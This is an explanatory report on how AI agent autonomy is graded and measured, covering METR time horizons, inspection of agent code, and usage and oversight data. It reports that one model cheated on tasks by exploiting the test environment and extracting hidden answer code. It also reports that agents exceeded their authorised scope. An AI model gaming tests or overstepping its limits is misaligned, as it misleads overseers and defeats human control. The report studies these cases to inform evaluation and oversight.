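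A hospital could start with the decision it has to make and choose the few grades relevant to it. One person who tried INSYTE mentioned the danger of putting a rigidly specified system into a very dynamic world. The hospital might turn a similar worry into a rule against running a system unsupervised if its environment scores at least 4 for dynamism and the system scores 2 or less for adaptiveness. This rule covers all 1,679,616 combinations of grades and rejects a sixth of them. The cart passes at night, but if the hospital runs it during visiting hours, when the corridors are crowded, the dynamism grade of its environment might rise from 1 to 4, and the cart would fail. Its level on Feng and colleagues' scale would be the same at both times.

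Another rule could apply to depth. Porter and colleagues point out that even experts are unlikely to be able to check a high-depth system while it works. If a supplier's safety case for such a system depends on a nurse catching its mistakes as they happen, the hospital should ask for a different safeguard. With rules like these, the hospital can use the information in the matrix to make a yes-or-no decision.

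*Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) reduces its own eight dimensions to a few types. Types are easier to remember than profiles, but some systems fall between them, as they do between the levels of a ladder.

Adding up the grades would be a poor way to compare risk. The cart's total is 15 and the agent's is 30, but that doesn't mean the agent is twice as risky. Porter and colleagues suggest that regulators and insurers might calculate a global risk score from INSYTE's patterns. But the eight dimensions don't include how much harm a mistake would do, or how well the system performs its task. A cart that delivers clean sheets has the same eight grades as one that delivers insulin, although leaving insulin on the wrong ward could harm a patient and leaving sheets there would not. A risk score would need a separate grade for the severity of harm,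 which the German commission's ladder is meant to provide.

Grades also go out of date. Engin and Hand (2025) argue in *Toward Adaptive Categories* that fixed categories are increasingly insufficient on their own, and that regulators should track how properties such as decision authority and process autonomy change. If the supplier adds a prescription-renewal tool to the appointments agent, the agent's breadth may rise by only one level, but the hospital should grade it again before switching the tool on.

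## How is the autonomy of deployed agents measured?

The hospital's appointments agent needs a nurse's approval before it acts on an email that mentions new symptoms. Someone who reads that rule in the settings would put the agent at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale of user roles. A tester might run the agent on a thousand old emails without help, find that it handles them correctly, and put it at level 5. The hospital's logs might show that the nurse approves every request within two seconds, which would suggest that she has stopped reading them.

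All three findings can be true at once, because the settings show what the hospital permits, the test shows what the agent can do without help, and the logs show how closely people supervise it in practice.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

The best-known test results come from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the *time horizon*. This is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

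METR first times people with the relevant expertise on each task. It then runs a model on the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and records how often the model succeeds. Finally, it fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 1 to near 0 as tasks get longer:

p(t) = 1 ÷ [1 + (t/H)^b].

Here t is the time a task takes a person, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and b controls how steeply that chance falls as t increases. H is the 50% time horizon, because p is 1/2 when t = H.

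Suppose a model attempts 40 tasks, ten at each of four lengths. With eight runs per task, it makes 80 attempts at each length.

| Time the task takes a person | Successes in 80 runs | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 75 | 94% |
| 1 hour | 64 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 40 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 16 | 20% |

A curve with H = 4 hours and b = 1 fits these results almost perfectly. The model's 50% horizon is four hours, and its 80% horizon, where the curve passes through 0.8, is one hour. So a model with a "four-hour horizon" still fails one in five of the jobs that take a person an hour. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends the 80% figure for deciding how much work to hand over without review.

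*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a simpler curve, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, again measured in human time. The success rate halves each time the task length increases by H, so p(t) = 2^(−t/H). For H = 4 hours, this gives an 80% horizon of about 77 minutes, not far from the logistic curve's 60. But it predicts success on only 6% of 16-hour tasks, where the logistic curve predicts 20%. The choice of curve therefore matters most for long tasks, and METR has the fewest of those.

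### How far to trust the numbers

A time horizon is only meaningful if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data on 228 software tasks, finds that overall, the time people need for a task predicts its difficulty for AI well. However, the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes, so one smooth curve describes that range less well.

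The human times are uncertain too. METR averages the successful human attempts at each task and treats the result as exact, even when few people tried it. If nobody succeeded, METR uses an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with these uncertainties included. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

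Yet the doubling time, which is how long the horizon of the best models takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that makes every horizon twice as long does not change how fast horizons grow. An error that grew with task length would change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have introduced such an error by recruiting stronger people for harder tasks, but could not test this with the published data.

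### The latest figures

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's o3 could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take human experts about 110 minutes. They also estimated that this "50% time horizon" had doubled about every seven months since 2019 for leading models. Later models soon approached the limits of what the task suite could measure.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Quality of the estimate |
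|---|---|---|
| o3 | About 110 minutes | Well within the range of the tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 4.9 hours | 95% interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | At the upper end of what METR could measure |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | Second-hand report of a result on newer, longer tasks |

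The figures for Opus 4.5 are Metavert's reading of METR's data file. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives those for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and METR has often estimated how long they take humans rather than measuring it.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold when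 it doubled every seven months.

The new suite also includes work that a program can't mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a working week therefore applies mostly to software tasks with a clear test of success. It isn't evidence that Astra could do a week of a research manager's job, much of which is deciding what is worth doing.

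### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and obtained three very different horizons from the same runs. METR (2026) explains that the model often cheated, by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task prohibited. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

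| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the suite's reliable range |

For example, the imaginary model from earlier succeeded without cheating in 16 of its 80 runs at 16-hour tasks. Suppose it cheated in 48 of the other runs and failed without cheating in the remaining 16. Its success rate is then 20% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 80% if they count it as success, and 50% if they discard the runs with cheating.

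None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks without the shortcut. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

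METR concluded that none of the numbers robustly measured the model's capabilities. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals. METR also believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If so, two testers with the same tasks and scoring rule could still get different horizons.

### What a horizon leaves out

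A time horizon measures the difficulty of the work a system can complete, so it is closer to a measure of goal complexity than of autonomy. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) warns that a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can work unattended. A model may take ten minutes to finish a task that takes a programmer five hours. A thermostat works unattended for years, but its task is too simple to give it a long time horizon.

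Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, cites METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview as showing that the model "could work for" at least 16 hours. METR's figure refers to tasks that would take a person that long. A manager who took Anthropic's wording literally might plan to leave the agent running overnight, although METR hadn't tested whether it could run for that long.

A horizon doesn't measure supervision either. The model works alone in every test run, so its score is the same whether customers later approve all of its actions or none. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the test can suggest that a model could work at level 5 on certain tasks, but the developer and the user decide the level at which it operates.

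A time horizon also doesn't show who chooses the goal, because the testers set every task. A model with a one-month horizon could be unable to reject or revise any instruction. Even when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, it chose a forbidden way to pass a test that METR had set.

### Inspecting the code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried to grade agents by reading the code of their scaffolds instead of running them. Their pilot covered applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework. An inspector looks for particular settings in the code and grades each application low, middle or high on five attributes.

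| Attribute | Low autonomy | Middle | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Specific tools that the developer has chosen | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing | A protected container that keeps the agent from changing the host computer | Both the internet and the host computer |
| Orchestration | Developers fix the order of steps | Flexible, but with a limit on the number of exchanges | No limit |
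| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for the user | Logs | No logs |

The fourth attribute is especially easy to find in AutoGen, where each agent has a setting called "human_input_mode", which can be "always", "terminate" or "never". An inspector can search for this setting in a few seconds, whereas testing the same behaviour would require giving the agent tasks and waiting to see when it asks for help.

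The first two attributes, which Cihon and colleagues group together as impact, resemble what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call efficacy. The other three concern oversight. Grading each attribute separately is useful because some applications are at the high extreme on some and the low extreme on others. For example, GPT-Academic can run any code on the host computer with no limit on the number of exchanges, but always consults its user. An average grade would make its autonomy look moderate and hide how much depends on the user's attention.

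Three researchers graded ten applications that Cihon and colleagues chose from popular and significant projects for developers. Eight could run any code, seven never consulted the user, and none received the low grade for actions or the high grade for observability. Developers want agents that act and logs that help them find faults, so the results may not hold for consumer products.

Agreement between the graders, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.64 overall, which the paper describes as substantial. Kappa is 0 if graders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. It was similar for orchestration (0.67) and the human in the loop (0.65), but much lower for observability (0.47) and actions (0.30), partly because developers can add their own tools that AutoGen's settings don't reveal.

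Even the attribute with an explicit setting was difficult to grade. Two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG_Ollama, each have one sub-agent that consults a person and others that do not. Under the grading rules, both should get the middle grade, but the published results give Dream Team the high grade and GraphRAG_Ollama the low one. Perhaps the graders thought that the person's contribution mattered more in one than in the other. That would be a sensible judgement, but nobody could make it by searching for a word in the code. Cihon and colleagues raise a similar problem when they ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several ways to find information is more or less autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click.

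Inspection showed that most developers kept AutoGen's defaults for human oversight. Composio, a platform for building agents, was an exception because it consistently overrode the default that runs code inside a protected container. A framework's designers can therefore influence the autonomy of many products through the default settings they choose.

### Documenting commercial agents

Inspecting an agent's code requires access to it, and companies often keep their code private. For the products in their AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues instead recorded six kinds of information. One is autonomy and control, and others include legal terms, safety and evaluation.

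The Index gives ChatGPT Agent a range of levels instead of a single one. The highest level alone would show a buyer what the product permits, as Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates would, but would not show a researcher how much autonomy people usually give it.

### Measuring autonomy in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use agents after release. It draws on complete sessions from Claude Code and a sample of 998,481 *tool calls* from Anthropic's public programming interface, which other companies use to build products on its models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. Claude classified the data because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading it themselves.

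One measure of autonomy in Claude Code is how long the agent works before it finishes, it asks a question or the user stops it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

Anthropic argues that the rise can't be due only to better models, since it was smooth across model releases. More trust, harder tasks, product improvements and changes in the user base could all have contributed. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that this may help explain the later fall.

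Experienced users supervised the agent differently from beginners.

| Behaviour | Less experienced users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Let Claude Code act without approving each step | About 20% of sessions | Over 40% of sessions |
| Interrupt it while it is working | 5% of turns | About 9% of turns |

Experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt the agent more often, so counting only approvals or only interruptions would lead to opposite conclusions about how closely they supervise. Anthropic interprets the pattern as users watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, though experienced users may also give the agent harder jobs that go wrong more often. Part of the drop in approvals may come from users learning to turn off the default setting, which asks for approval of every action.

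Claude Code also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches, while only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. These counts don't measure whether an agent asks about the right things.

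In the wider sample, about 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% figure is probably an overestimate, because checks found that Claude sometimes identified a person where there was none. Human involvement was lower for complex work, at 67% of tool calls compared with 87% for the simplest.

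Anthropic sampled individual actions rather than whole jobs, so the 0.8% doesn't measure how many jobs include an irreversible action. An agent that edits a draft 200 times and then emails it to a customer takes an irreversible action in every job, but in only one of every 201 tool calls, or 0.5%. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample gives extra weight to jobs with many steps and that it can't group the calls into sessions.

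Claude also scored the calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Routine checks that a computer system was working averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 and 4.4. These results support treating autonomy and risk as separate properties. Anthropic didn't define what each number means, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing groups of actions.

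### Do people give agents less autonomy than they could handle?

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. To support this, it compares METR's task-length estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with the 99.9th percentile turn length in Claude Code, about 42 minutes, even though it warns that the two aren't directly comparable.

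The warning is more convincing than the conclusion. The five hours are a person's working time, while the 42 minutes are the agent's. If the agent works eight times as fast as a programmer, it does 5.6 hours of the programmer's work in 42 minutes, and the gap disappears. A 50% horizon is also a poor guide to how much autonomy an agent can handle, because the agent fails half the tasks of that length, and few employers would let someone with that failure rate work unsupervised.

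Anthropic has better evidence from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The model also changed during those months, so the figures don't show that the earlier model could have managed with less help.

Ramez Naam reads the evidence from use in the opposite way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real work. In his reading, figures on AI use inside OpenAI and Google show that real work is much messier than the benchmarks and that agents can handle only much shorter tasks there. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict.

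Real jobs have vague requests and no automatic marking, so it is reasonable to expect agents to do worse at them. Some of the gap may still come from how each company chooses tasks and defines success. Naam and Anthropic may not completely contradict each other, because people could be too cautious with agents on routine programming, where results are easy to check, and still be right to supervise them closely on research.

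### How much research does Claude lead?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of the company's AI research and development its models carry out. The index grades work by AL levels, and AL4 covers work that Claude "leads" while people supervise. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

"Leads" suggests planning autonomy and a good deal of executive autonomy, but not goal autonomy, since people still supervise. A rise to 26% does not necessarily mean that Claude now does a quarter of the work people used to do. A laboratory with 100 projects, one of them led by Claude, might use cheap AI labour to add 34 small projects that nobody would otherwise have attempted. If Claude led all of the new projects, its share would rise from 1% to 26% (35 of 134), while people still led the same 99 projects.

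Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. For its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic likewise asked Claude to judge how much autonomy people had given it. A model can read far more records than a team of people could, and it may apply the same standard throughout. But if a new version of the rater is more inclined to describe Claude as leading, the index will rise even if the work hasn't changed. A good check would be to have people grade a random sample from February and August without knowing which month each record came from.

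A related question is how much AI speeds up AI development. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that development there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Readers can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also doesn't show whether people or AI led the research, since a team could double its speed by giving every researcher an excellent assistant that never acts without approval.

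### Checking an assigned level

Several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that agents had acted beyond their authorised scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test for this behaviour. Because agents can exceed their scope, an assigned autonomy level is better understood as a claim about how the agent and its users will behave than as a guarantee, and someone has to check that claim against the logs.

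Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. It recommends asking instead whether people can notice problems and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from lighter rules, but the hospital's nurse illustrates its point. A rule that she must approve each request is easy to verify, but it achieves very little if she approves every one in two seconds.

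It is harder to establish whether she could intervene effectively. The hospital could occasionally add fictitious requests that she should refuse, such as postponing an appointment for a patient with sudden chest pain, and record how often she does. If she approves most of them, the agent is working at level 5, regardless of its configured level.
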